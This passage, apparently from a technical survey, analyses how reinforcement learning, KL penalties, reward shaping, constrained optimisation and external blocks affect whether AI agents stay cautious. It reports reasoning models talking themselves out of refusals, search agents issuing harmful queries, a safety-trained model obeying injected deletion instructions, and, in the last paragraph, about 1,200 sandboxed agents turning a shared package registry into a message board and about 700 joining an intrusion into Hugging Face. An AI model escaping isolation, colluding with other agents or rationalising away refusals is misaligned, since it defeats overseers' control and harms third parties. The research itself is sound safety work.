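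The formula could teach a model to stop writing the cue down, because a model that mentions the gap in sentence 10 of 40 and guesses anyway earns 0.125, while one that guesses without mentioning it earns 0.5. The researchers saw no sign of this, as the first mention stayed in about the same place or moved earlier.

SURE improved abstention by an average of 14.7% across four models, lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points, and shortened the reasoning by 44%. But a plain reward for correct answers and warranted abstentions often improved abstention as much or more. On most categories of AbstentionBench, the plain reward raised abstention from 69% to 85%, compared with 77% for SURE. SURE led to shorter reasoning and better accuracy on answerable questions than the plain reward did.

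About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. At that share, a model that could not tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones should refuse everything. Accuracy on answerable questions barely fell under either reward, so the models must have had a usable cue for telling them apart or acquired one quickly.

In a comparison on one Qwen model, the classifier-based method of Liu and colleagues did not increase abstention over a prompt that already asked the model to abstain (79% for both), while SURE reached 83%. The classifier also made the model abstain on 33% of answerable questions, compared with 18% for SURE.

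In Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, the model must first write a verdict on whether the question is answerable, and if the verdict is no, it must abstain immediately. Supervised examples teach the format. GRPO then rewards correct answers, warranted abstentions, and verdicts that match the final behaviour, while needless abstentions carry a one-point penalty. The trained models abstained in nearly 100% of the cases where they recognized that the question was unanswerable.

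That figure leaves out the cases where a model noticed nothing. An agent that had to write down whether each deletion was reversible would be less likely to delete the photographs after recognizing them as irreplaceable, but it would still delete any folder it wrongly judged replaceable.

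## What later reinforcement learning does to caution learned from examples

Developers usually teach caution through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples, then train the same model with reinforcement learning. SFT sets the probability of each action at the start of reinforcement learning, such as the file-tidying agent's 30% chance of stopping in hazardous tasks. If the recipe includes a KL penalty, the SFT model is also the reference model that the penalty pulls the policy back toward.

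### What a KL penalty can hold

For a single prompt, training with the penalty maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's policy and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total, so $r(a) - \beta\log(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$ must be the same for every action. Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

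$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\!\big(r(a)/\beta\big), \qquad \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If an action earns 1 less reward than its rival, its odds against that rival fall to 0.37 times their original value when the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, and to 0.000045 times when $\beta$ is 0.1. Two actions that earn the same reward keep their original proportions. Without the penalty, the more common of the two tends to become even more common, so when rewards are equal, the penalty changes the outcome however small its weight.

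The table applies the formula to a hazardous task in which the reference model stops 30% of the time.

| Reward for stopping | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.04$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 less than for proceeding | 14% | 0.002% | practically 0% |
| Same as for proceeding | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 more than for proceeding | 54% | 99.99% | practically 100% |

The penalty weight $\beta$ would have to be at least 0.27 to keep the rate of stopping above 1% when stopping earns one point less. That is nearly seven times the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*. A stronger penalty also makes it harder to bring back a rare action. If SFT left the rate of stopping at one in a million and stopping earned one point more, the optimal policy would stop in about three attempts per million at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 per million at $\beta = 0.1$.

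Many recipes for reasoning models omit the KL penalty, and others keep it weak. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) used weights of 0.0001 and 0.001. With a weight of 0.001, an action that earns one point less keeps only $e^{-1000}$ of its odds at the optimum, so the penalty does not protect it there. However, training may stop long before it reaches the optimum.

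The penalty is also slow to restore an action that has become rare, because its gradient on the action's logit is multiplied by $\pi(a)$, just as the reward's is. If the agent stops in 0.01% of attempts and the reference model stops in 30%, a penalty weight of 0.04 raises the logit of stopping at a rate of only 0.00003. The penalty is computed only on rollouts from training, so a hazard that never appears there adds nothing to it.

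Cho and colleagues use the optimum to analyse safety. Let $s$ be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The share of safe responses to a prompt then changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s,\,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}, \qquad w = \exp(r/\beta)$$

If safe and unsafe responses are equally likely to earn the reward, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. In the first row of the table, the covariance is negative because stopping, the safe response, forfeits a point.

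When safety and reward are not independent, they prove that the change can't exceed the square root of the $\chi^2$ divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. With a small $\beta$ and a reward of 0 or 1, this limit is close to $\sqrt{(1-\mu)/\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the reference model's success rate. At a success rate of 50% the limit is 1, which rules out nothing. The useful part of the theory is therefore the independence condition.

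### Measurements that point in different directions

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) and *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found that caution weakened when models were trained further on harmless tasks. Cho and colleagues found that it survived, and *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that it mostly survived.

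| Study | Later training | Measure of caution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on factual questions, with a search tool | Refusal of harmful requests | Less than 1 point |
| Yang and colleagues | Same | Safety of search queries when a search precedes any refusal | Up to 69.6% lower |
| Yong and Bach | Imitation, reinforcement learning or both, mainly on mathematics, science and code | Harmful requests answered | From under 5% to 60–95% |
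| Cho and colleagues | RLVR on mathematics or code | Harmful answers to harmful requests | −3.2 points |
| Elcock and colleagues | GRPO on mathematics or code | 15 aspects of alignment | 1.53 points on average, in either direction |

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, rewarding them for matching the correct answer exactly and using the required format. The trained models still refused harmful requests, often by searching for something harmless instead, such as the legal consequences of a crime. But when a response began with a search, they tended to issue several harmful queries in a row. The instruction-tuned models they started from also became less safe in this situation, but to a smaller degree.

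Over 200 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose while the safety of these queries fell. The researchers attribute this to a reward that favours queries closely matching the question, which helps when the question is factual but is dangerous when the request is harmful. Testing only for refusals would have missed the drop in query safety.

Yong and Bach compared nine reasoning models with the models they came from, using 313 harmful requests. The reasoning models often talked themselves out of refusing, for example by assuming that the user was a security professional although the request didn't say so. In more than 85% of these cases, the model's reasoning had correctly identified the request as harmful. When the researchers asked directly, the models they tested also classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe, so they could still recognize harmful requests but often no longer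 refused them.

Most of these nine models had learned to reason at least partly by imitation, so the 60–95% range does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. But the two that had learned through reinforcement learning alone also answered most of the harmful requests. When the researchers retrained one of the imitation-trained models with 50 added examples of reasoning about safety, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests.

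Cho and colleagues tested models on five sets of harmful requests before and after training. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, RLVR lowered the average by 0.019 and SFT raised it by 0.828. The SFT models had learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

The RLVR average also combines models that started with very different levels of caution. On the largest set, which has 1,000 requests, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model gave harmful answers to 62.6% before training and 38.0% after one of the RLVR runs. The 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model went from 9.9% to 15.7%, though its results on the four smaller sets hardly changed. The average can therefore hide a modest loss of caution in a model that started out more cautious.

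Elcock and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training four instruction-tuned models on the same tasks with RLVR and with SFT. The average shift was 1.53 percentage points under RLVR and 4.96 under SFT. Based on a statistical test, 47 of the 60 combinations of model and aspect stayed within 5 points of their starting value under RLVR, 3 shifted, and 10 were unclear.

All three shifts occurred in Llama-3.1-8B. It refused more adversarial requests and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it also answered more questions in a test of whether models make up facts, which includes questions about things that don't exist. This loss of abstention resembles the one under the binary reward, although here the training tasks were mathematics and programming. With the 5-point margin, a model could lose a few points of caution and still count as unchanged.

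The researchers also added a KL penalty to SFT in two of the models. Across a finer set of measures, the average shift fell from 4.68 points without the penalty to 4.26 at a weight of 0.05 and 2.29 at 0.5. The penalty limited improvements as well as losses, and SFT with the penalty still preserved alignment less well than RLVR. A weak penalty is therefore unlikely to be the main reason RLVR changes so little. One likely reason is that RLVR reinforces only responses the model already produces.

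### When caution competes with the reward

One possible explanation for these results is that later training removes caution where it lowers reward and mostly preserves it where training never elicits it. The covariance formula predicts the removal, and abstention under a binary reward is the clearest example. Mathematics training contains no harmful requests, so refusing them never lowers the reward, and refusal mostly survived in the studies by Cho and colleagues and Elcock and colleagues.

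The search agents are a less direct example. They trained on ordinary questions, so training did not penalize caution on harmful ones. But it did reward copying the question into the search query, and the agents did the same with harmful requests whenever they searched before refusing. Yang and colleagues added a penalty on internal activations associated with harmful queries, which restored safety to its original level without reducing accuracy. The habit that had displaced caution was therefore not needed for accurate answers.

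The loss of caution is harder to explain in the two models in Yong and Bach's comparison that were trained by reinforcement learning alone. Reasoning training may reward a model for interpreting a problem in a way that lets it solve the problem, such as by assuming that the user means well. If so, training again rewarded a habit that conflicts with caution. But this explanation comes after the fact, and almost any loss of caution could be attributed to some habit.

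As a counterexample, the computer-use agent trained by Kang and colleagues kept nearly all of its attack avoidance after a short reinforcement learning run that rewarded it only for completing ordinary tasks. The habit of completing tasks did not displace its caution, though it might in a longer run. There is therefore strong evidence that caution disappears when it lowers reward on the same prompts, but much weaker evidence about when a rewarded habit will spread to other prompts.

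*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a direct test of the reward's effect, in which copies of one model would train on the same prompts and only the rewarded behaviour would differ. The OpenAI researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. When the reward favoured these traits, the model did better than one trained on ordinary data on 44 of 53 independent tests, by 9.1 percentage points on average. When the reward instead favoured general helpfulness and following instructions in the same conversations, none of ten representative tests improved significantly.

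The reward therefore mattered more than the situations. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the reward had penalized caution, because helpfulness doesn't necessarily conflict with caution. The trained model also refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the model with ordinary data, and the additional refusals were probably unnecessary.

The paper also reports that these traits partly survived later fine-tuning on harmful examples. The comparison model in that test had not gone through reinforcement learning, so any large reinforcement learning run might have had the same effect.

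### How the depth of earlier training and memory delay a reversal

Later training sometimes rewards a model for doing the opposite of what it learned to do in the same situations. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses how long the earlier behaviour then lasts. The agent in the paper chooses between completing a task and following a rule. In some situations, people always reward following the rule. The agent then enters a sandbox, where an automatic scorer rewards only completing the task.

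In the simplest version, the agent counts how often each action was the rewarded one, starting from one imaginary observation of each. After $m$ observations in favour of the rule and $n$ contrary ones in the sandbox, it breaks the rule with probability

$$\frac{1+n}{2+m+n}$$

Suppose the file-tidying agent learned this way from 100 hazardous folders in which stopping was right. It would delete such a folder 1% of the time. That rate would rise to 17% after 20 contrary observations and to 50% after 100. Brennan and colleagues call $m$ the depth of the earlier training.

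| Depth of earlier training | Contrary observations until the agent breaks the rule half the time | Median until the first violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Unlimited, but the agent forgets | 7 | 5 |

The number of contrary observations needed to reverse the caution grows in proportion to its depth, $m$, but the number before the first violation grows only as about the square root of $m$. Each contrary observation raises the chance of a violation by roughly $1/m$, so the expected number of violations after $n$ observations is about $n^2/(2m)$. The first violation comes sooner when there are many copies of the agent. At a depth of 1,000, a single copy first violates the rule after a median of 37 observations, but with 100 copies, the median before any of them does is 4 observations per copy.

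The last row describes an agent that moves its probability 10% of the way toward whatever the latest observation rewarded. After 7 contrary observations, it has lost half the effect of its earlier training, however extensive that training was.

Unlike a policy-gradient learner, this agent always learns which action would have earned the reward, even when it took a different one, so an action can never disappear for lack of samples. To get closer to real training, Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks in 144 situations. Some networks learned to predict which action people would reward. Others learned from the rewards of their own actions using REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. Networks with replay drew each batch from their whole history, while those without it used only the newest observation. The networks trained on about 139 observations per situation with human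 rewards, then about 21 per situation in the sandbox.

| Network | Replay | Rule violations after the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the rewarded action | Whole history | 12% |
| Predicts the rewarded action | None | over 99% |
| REINFORCE | Whole history | at most 0.01% |
| REINFORCE | None | 100% |

The predicting network with replay closely followed the formula, which gives 13%. In longer runs with replay, networks with earlier training of depth 14, 139 and 1,389 reached 50% violations after 15, 129 and 1,197 contrary observations per situation, respectively. Without replay, one contrary observation per situation was enough at every depth. Replaying only the latest 20,000 observations protected the rule nearly as well as replaying everything, but replaying only the latest 2,000 gave little protection.

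REINFORCE with replay resisted the sandbox best because it optimizes for the highest average reward. In the replayed history, observations in favour of the rule still far outnumbered those against it, so always following the rule remained the best policy. This is dangerous when cases look alike and caution is right in only a minority of them. If stopping earns the reward in 20% of such cases and proceeding earns it in the other 80%, REINFORCE moves toward never stopping, while the predicting network learns to stop about 20% of the time.

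Without replay, REINFORCE recovered an action that it had almost stopped taking, which seems to contradict the account of extinction. The setup made recovery easier than under GRPO. REINFORCE compared rewards with a running average over past tasks, so an action that failed in every sample still received a negative advantage, whereas GRPO would have given no signal. The network also used the same weights in situations where it already took the task action often, so what it learned there could spread.

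These networks are tiny, and those without replay took four gradient steps on copies of a single observation, so their results can't be used to predict how quickly a language model would reverse. Ordinary reinforcement learning on new tasks resembles training without replay, unless developers mix in earlier safety tasks. But in the experiments where refusal survived, later training didn't reward compliance with harmful requests, whereas the sandbox rewarded the opposite of caution at every exposure. Similarly, the skills that replay protected in control agents were ones that current training didn't exercise. Brennan and colleagues propose testing both training order and memory on a language model, with a KL penalty as a further comparison.

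Some evidence from language models suggests that trained behaviour lasts longer when earlier training also covers the principles behind it, but this evidence comes only from later SFT. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) started from two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to avoid self-interested harm in simulated scenarios. One had learned this only from example responses, while the other had first trained on synthetic documents about the principles behind the behaviour. After further SFT on unrelated, harmless prompts, the version trained only on responses lost up to 88% of the improvement and the other lost up to 39%.

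Each version had only one run, so the difference could partly be chance. The result also shows that SFT can erase a safe behaviour without any examples that contradict it. The later examples contained the model's own answers to general prompts, and training on them may have moved the model back toward its original behaviour.

### Learned caution compared with a prohibition

An agent that learns by counting never completely stops violating the rule, even if people always reward following it. Brennan and colleagues therefore compare it with agents that start with a stronger presumption in favour of the rule. The strongest presumption is a prohibition, which makes the task action unavailable. The table covers 139 encounters with one situation. The last column shows the case where people reward the task action in 5% of encounters.

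| What the designer builds in | Expected violations by one copy | Chance that none of 100 copies violates the rule | Chance that 100 copies survive if the rule is sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One imaginary example of each action | 4.5 | under 0.01% | 92% |
| 10,000 imaginary examples of observing the rule | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 99% confidence that the rule has no exceptions | 0.010 | 37% | 4% |
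| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

The last column bases survival on the paper's evolutionary model, in which only copies that take the rewarded action continue. If people reward the task action and no copy takes it, the whole deployment ends.

The designs also react differently to a later sandbox. If each agent starts with 100 observations in favour of the rule, the one with 10,000 imaginary examples needs about 10,100 contrary observations to reach 50% violations. The agent with 99% confidence needs only 100, the same as the agent in the first row, because one contrary observation disproves its belief that there are no exceptions. No number of contrary observations would change a prohibition, but a softmax policy can't represent one.

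A mistaken prohibition does so much harm only under the assumption that a copy disappears whenever it takes the wrong action. This is too harsh for the file-tidying agent, since a needless question only wastes a little time. Brennan and colleagues also analyse a milder case, in which copies that decline a rewarded task can sometimes continue. In that case, always obeying a prohibition can be the best policy even if the prohibition is occasionally wrong. An agent could then stop every time until its estimate of how often deletion is right passes a threshold. In a sandbox, the delay before its first violation would be proportional to the depth of its earlier training, rather than to the square root of that depth.

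## Reward shaping, constraint penalties and fixed prohibitions

Developers who want an agent to keep a rare safe option can change the reward to favor it or block the dangerous alternative outside the model. Some reward changes cannot help because they leave the ranking of the actions unchanged.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping adds rewards to help an agent find a goal faster, but badly chosen ones can teach it unintended behavior. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

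Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping without this flaw. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, a bicycle that approaches the goal and then turns back loses exactly what it gained, so circling earns nothing extra.

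They proved that the best policy with these extras is also the best policy without them. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows any policy through states $s_1, s_2$ and so on. The extras add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s)$$

because every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (With $\gamma = 1$, the final state must have a potential of zero.) The expected total reward $Q(s,a)$ therefore becomes $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The subtracted amount is the same for every action, so their ranking doesn't change. If proceeding is worth 1 and stopping 0, a potential of 5 turns these values into −4 and −5, and proceeding is still better by one point. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in at least some tasks.

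Potential-based shaping can still speed up learning. Klassen notes that if the potential equals each state's value under the best policy, every state has a value of zero after shaping, which makes learning easy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that for several algorithms that store estimates of $Q$, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial estimates. This head start can help the agent find a safe option that the reward favours, but it cannot keep an option in the policy if the reward never favours it.

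Under GRPO with whole-response rewards, even the head start disappears. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives GRPO as a basic policy gradient with $\gamma = 1$, one reward at the end of the response and the group's average as the baseline. If a trainer adds shaping terms to that reward and the final potential is zero, they sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

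All rollouts in a group share the same starting state $s_0$, the prompt, so its potential shifts every reward in the group by the same constant, and subtracting the mean removes that constant. If the prompt's potential is 0.4, a group with seven rewards of 0 and one of 1 becomes seven of −0.4 and one of 0.6, but the advantages are still −0.38 and +2.65.

The shaping terms no longer cancel if the final potential depends on what the agent did. If that potential is 0.5 after the agent asks a question and 0 otherwise, asking earns an ordinary bonus of half a point. The terms also don't cancel if the trainer credits each token only with its own shaping term. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of credit on mathematics in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They cut each solution into six segments, estimated the chance of success at each cut by sampling continuations,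 and credited each segment with the change in that estimate. After the same number of updates, a small Qwen model trained this way was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with plain GRPO. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, and when both methods generated the same number of tokens, it was 14.3 points less accurate.

In that experiment the potential was an estimate of success, so steps that led to correct answers received more credit. If a developer instead gave a high potential to states in which the agent has asked a question, crediting tokens this way would make asking more likely, even if it didn't increase the final reward. The developer might want that, but the theorem would no longer apply.

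### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the file-tidying agent can't tell hazardous tasks from ordinary ones, and stopping now earns 0 in both. Proceeding earns 1 in an ordinary task and $-P$ in a hazardous one. If a share $q$ of tasks is hazardous, proceeding earns $(1-q) - qP$ on average, so stopping pays when

$$P > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

If 1% of tasks are hazardous, the penalty must exceed 99 times the ordinary reward. For tasks worth ten times as much, it must exceed 990 times the ordinary reward. Brennan and colleagues point out that a large enough task reward can outweigh any finite penalty.

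A penalty this large would make the agent stop in every task, because it can't tell hazardous tasks from ordinary ones. With better detection, the required penalty is smaller and the agent stops in fewer tasks. For example, it might detect a cue, such as a missing backup, in 90% of hazardous tasks and in some ordinary ones.

| Ordinary tasks with the cue | Share of tasks with the cue that are hazardous | Penalty above which stopping at the cue pays |
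|---|---|---|
| All tasks look alike | 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 15% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 48% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.11 |

In the 5% row, a penalty of 10 makes the agent's best policy to stop when the cue is present and proceed when it is absent, but the agent still deletes the photographs in the 10% of hazardous tasks that lack the cue. With a penalty of 1,000, its best policy would be to stop in every task, because about 1 in 940 tasks without the cue is hazardous. One way to improve the cue is to train a separate network to recognize danger, as Lipton and colleagues did with intrinsic fear.

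These calculations assume that a larger penalty has a larger effect on training. In standard GRPO it often doesn't, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a hazardous task where seven rollouts proceed and one stops, the stop gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 99. So if the agent treats all tasks alike, the ordinary tasks still outweigh the hazardous ones, however large the penalty.

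The version of GRPO that Kang and colleagues used for their computer-use agent subtracts the mean without this division. The one attempt that stopped would then get an advantage of +86.6 with a penalty of 99, and +0.875 with a penalty of 1. But a single hazardous task could dominate a batch, and a trainer that caps the size of each update would reduce the effect of the larger penalty.

If all eight rollouts proceed, the group provides no learning signal, however large the penalty is. A baseline averaged over many tasks, like the one Brennan and colleagues used for their REINFORCE networks, would avoid this.

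Developers can instead give the agent a bonus $b$ for stopping. In a hazardous task where proceeding earns 0, even a small bonus makes stopping the better action. In an ordinary task, the agent maximizes its reward by stopping whenever its chance of success is below $b$. A bonus of 0.3 therefore encourages it to give up on harmless tasks where it expects a less than 30% chance of success, much as a fixed reward for abstaining led some models to abstain on most questions. If the agent receives the bonus for every question it asks, it can also collect more reward by asking ten questions where one would do, just as the bicycle agent collected reward by riding in circles. Giving the bonus only when a check confirms that the task was hazardous avoids both problems, but developers have to build that check.

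### Setting a limit instead of a price

Constrained reinforcement learning lets developers specify how often an agent may do something harmful, and training then sets the penalty. Let $J_R$ be the expected reward, $J_C$ the probability of a violation and $d$ the highest acceptable probability. Training looks for

$$\max_\pi\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the current penalty per violation. After each batch, with measured violation rate $\hat C$ and learning rate $\eta$, the multiplier changes to

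$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\big)$$

It rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adapted this to GRPO and found that if the trainer combines reward and violations before standardizing them, components that vary little within the group lose weight. Suppose half of a group's rollouts earn the reward, so its standard deviation is 0.5. With one violation among eight rollouts, the standard deviation of the violations is 0.33, and they get about two thirds of the relative weight that the multiplier specifies. With one violation among 64 rollouts, they get about a quarter. Girgis and colleagues therefore standardize the reward and the violations separately before combining them.

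They tested this on a driving benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. The constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. They also tried an all-or-nothing reward, which is zero if the car breaks any of the benchmark's hard rules. The table gives results for the real scenes.

| | Scenes without an at-fault collision | Scenes within the drivable area | Progress along the route |
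|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 83.6% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.4% |
| Constrained, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Constrained, standardized first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 79.6% |

The constrained models drove more safely, but none reached 99% on either of these constraints. Under the all-or-nothing reward, collisions became more common than before training. Girgis and colleagues attribute this reward's poor results to a learning signal that collapses whenever the car breaks a rule, because the reward then no longer distinguishes good driving from bad.

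Violations were common in this experiment, so it doesn't test rare hazards. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, a batch of 1,024 independent rollouts contains no violation with probability $0.999^{1024}$, or 36%. The multiplier falls after each such batch, even if the limit is 0.05%, half the true rate. A batch's estimate of the violation rate is right on average, but its typical error is about as large as the rate itself. Reducing that error to a tenth of the rate would take about 100,000 rollouts.

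GRPO samples several rollouts per task, so the rollouts in a batch are not independent. A batch of 1,024 might contain eight rollouts for each of 128 tasks. If violations occur only in one task in a thousand, and the agent always commits them there, 88% of batches contain none. In the other batches, all eight rollouts of the hazardous task usually contain the same violation. Standardizing these identical violation scores within the group makes them zero, so even a very large multiplier has no effect on that task.

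Pooling older batches gives a steadier estimate, but those batches come from earlier versions of the policy. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the multiplier overshot when it was updated frequently from large sets of samples, many of them from earlier policies. At a violation rate of 0.1%, the pool of 100,000 rollouts would span almost 100 batches.

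Even with good estimates, the multiplier reacts late. It accumulates past violations, so it keeps rising until the violation rate drops below the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) shows that this makes the penalty and the violation rate oscillate out of step. Its method also adjusts the penalty according to how far the violation rate currently exceeds the limit and the trend in that excess, as an industrial controller does. This dampened the oscillation and greatly reduced violations. With rare violations, though, the trend would be even harder to estimate than the rate.

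*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) argues that a penalty on expected cost leads to poor credit assignment because it averages over all trajectories. Its method adds the cost so far to the state and penalizes each trajectory that exceeds the limit. Girgis and colleagues also score each trajectory for its own violations, but their multiplier still depends on the batch average.

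### Rewarding safety and task success together

For agents that operate a computer, Kang and colleagues propose multiplying task success by safety:

$$r = r_c \times r_s$$

Here $r_c$ measures from 0 to 1 how well the agent completed the task, and $r_s$ is 1 if it never triggered a hazard and 0 otherwise. A detector checks every step, because an agent could enter a password on a fake page and then restore the screen to a harmless state. The task can always be finished safely despite the hazard, so an agent can't earn the full reward by refusing.

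This reward doesn't favour stopping over causing harm. An agent that stops early has $r_c = 0$ and one that finishes unsafely has $r_s = 0$, so both score zero. If one of eight rollouts finishes safely, five finish unsafely and two stop early, the safe one gets an advantage of +0.875 under the method's version of GRPO, and the other seven get −0.125 each. When a hazard leaves no safe way to finish the task, every rollout scores zero, so the reward can't teach the agent to refuse. Kang and colleagues therefore taught refusal separately, through supervised examples.

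The product would work for the file-tidying agent if asking about the photographs and then following the answer counted as completing the task. Developers could also give partial credit for stopping without harm, but that is the same as the earlier bonus. With a credit of 0.3, the agent earns more by giving up whenever its chance of finishing safely is below 30%.

Kang and colleagues used the conditions of the joint reward to select examples for supervised fine-tuning. This selection yielded 460 safe solutions from 914 tasks with hazards. Their reinforcement learning stage rewarded only task success, so the small loss of attack avoidance there is not evidence about the joint reward. Their comparisons of training data, all with the same number of supervised training steps, are more informative about combining the two goals.

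| Supervised examples | Tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and safe handling of hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Replacing safe solutions with more refusals lowered task success by more than five points without improving attack avoidance. Examples of handling hazards improved task success but prevented few attacks by themselves. An agent seems to need practice in both stopping and continuing safely, since neither kind of example made up for the lack of the other.

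Kang and colleagues also cite earlier work by Sha and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning in simulated tool environments to teach an agent to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. The file-tidying agent needs to learn the last of these behaviours.

### Limits enforced outside the model

A program between the agent and the file system could block the deletion of any folder without a backup until the user confirms it. This external limit would work whether the agent stops by itself in 30% of hazardous tasks or in one in a million. The program can also rule out a deletion completely, which a softmax policy can't.

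*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares such an override with a Lagrange multiplier in simulated control tasks, where an agent chooses how long to wait between control updates. With the override, there were no hard violations, by construction. With the multiplier and a limit of 1%, the best version of the pendulum agent had a violation rate of 8% and the final version had a rate of 43%, with large differences between runs. For the quadrotor, the rates were 35% and 59%. The best version of the agent for balancing a pole on a cart had almost no violations, but it waited only about half as long between updates as the agent with the override.

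*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes how to block catastrophic actions during training. When the agent tries one, the system doesn't carry it out, returns the agent to the same state and gives it a very negative reward. This prevents the catastrophe without changing the best policy. However, the block must also detect catastrophic actions that nobody has listed, which is difficult.

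The penalty is needed because blocking an action without one can make an agent less cautious. If the system turns each attempted deletion into a question and doesn't penalise the attempt, attempting to delete and asking first earn the same reward, and policy-gradient training then favours whichever is already more common. An agent that learned to rely on the block would be dangerous if the block were removed.

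Developers can't safely stop blocking catastrophic actions after training, even if they penalize those actions. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a human overseer first blocked every catastrophe. Later, when only a penalty discouraged catastrophes, the agents kept causing them. One policy-gradient agent had mastered the Atari game Pong, but its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. The catastrophe rate fell only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero, which suggests that the agents had been forgetting to avoid catastrophes as they continued to learn.

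In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that training can't make an agent's actions safe. Whether a deletion is harmful depends on what the user authorized, which they argue is missing from the text the model sees. They want a monitor outside the model to compare each action with the permissions the user granted, and allow it, narrow it or ask a person.

Part of their evidence is a model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in retrieved content. In 78% of attacks of one kind, it obeyed a request to delete a user account as a demonstration, while the original model refused. Models with such training also failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original. Safety training can therefore backfire, but these results don't show that it always does. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, refusal examples greatly improved attack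 avoidance. Users can also state in the prompt what they authorize.

The main objection to fixed limits is that they can be wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) observes that developers can often avoid catastrophes by hard-coding rules against them, but anticipating every failure becomes harder as agents gain autonomy. Brennan and colleagues describe an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents each worked in an isolated environment. The isolation failed because it left open a shared route, an internal package registry, which the agents discovered and turned into a message board. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

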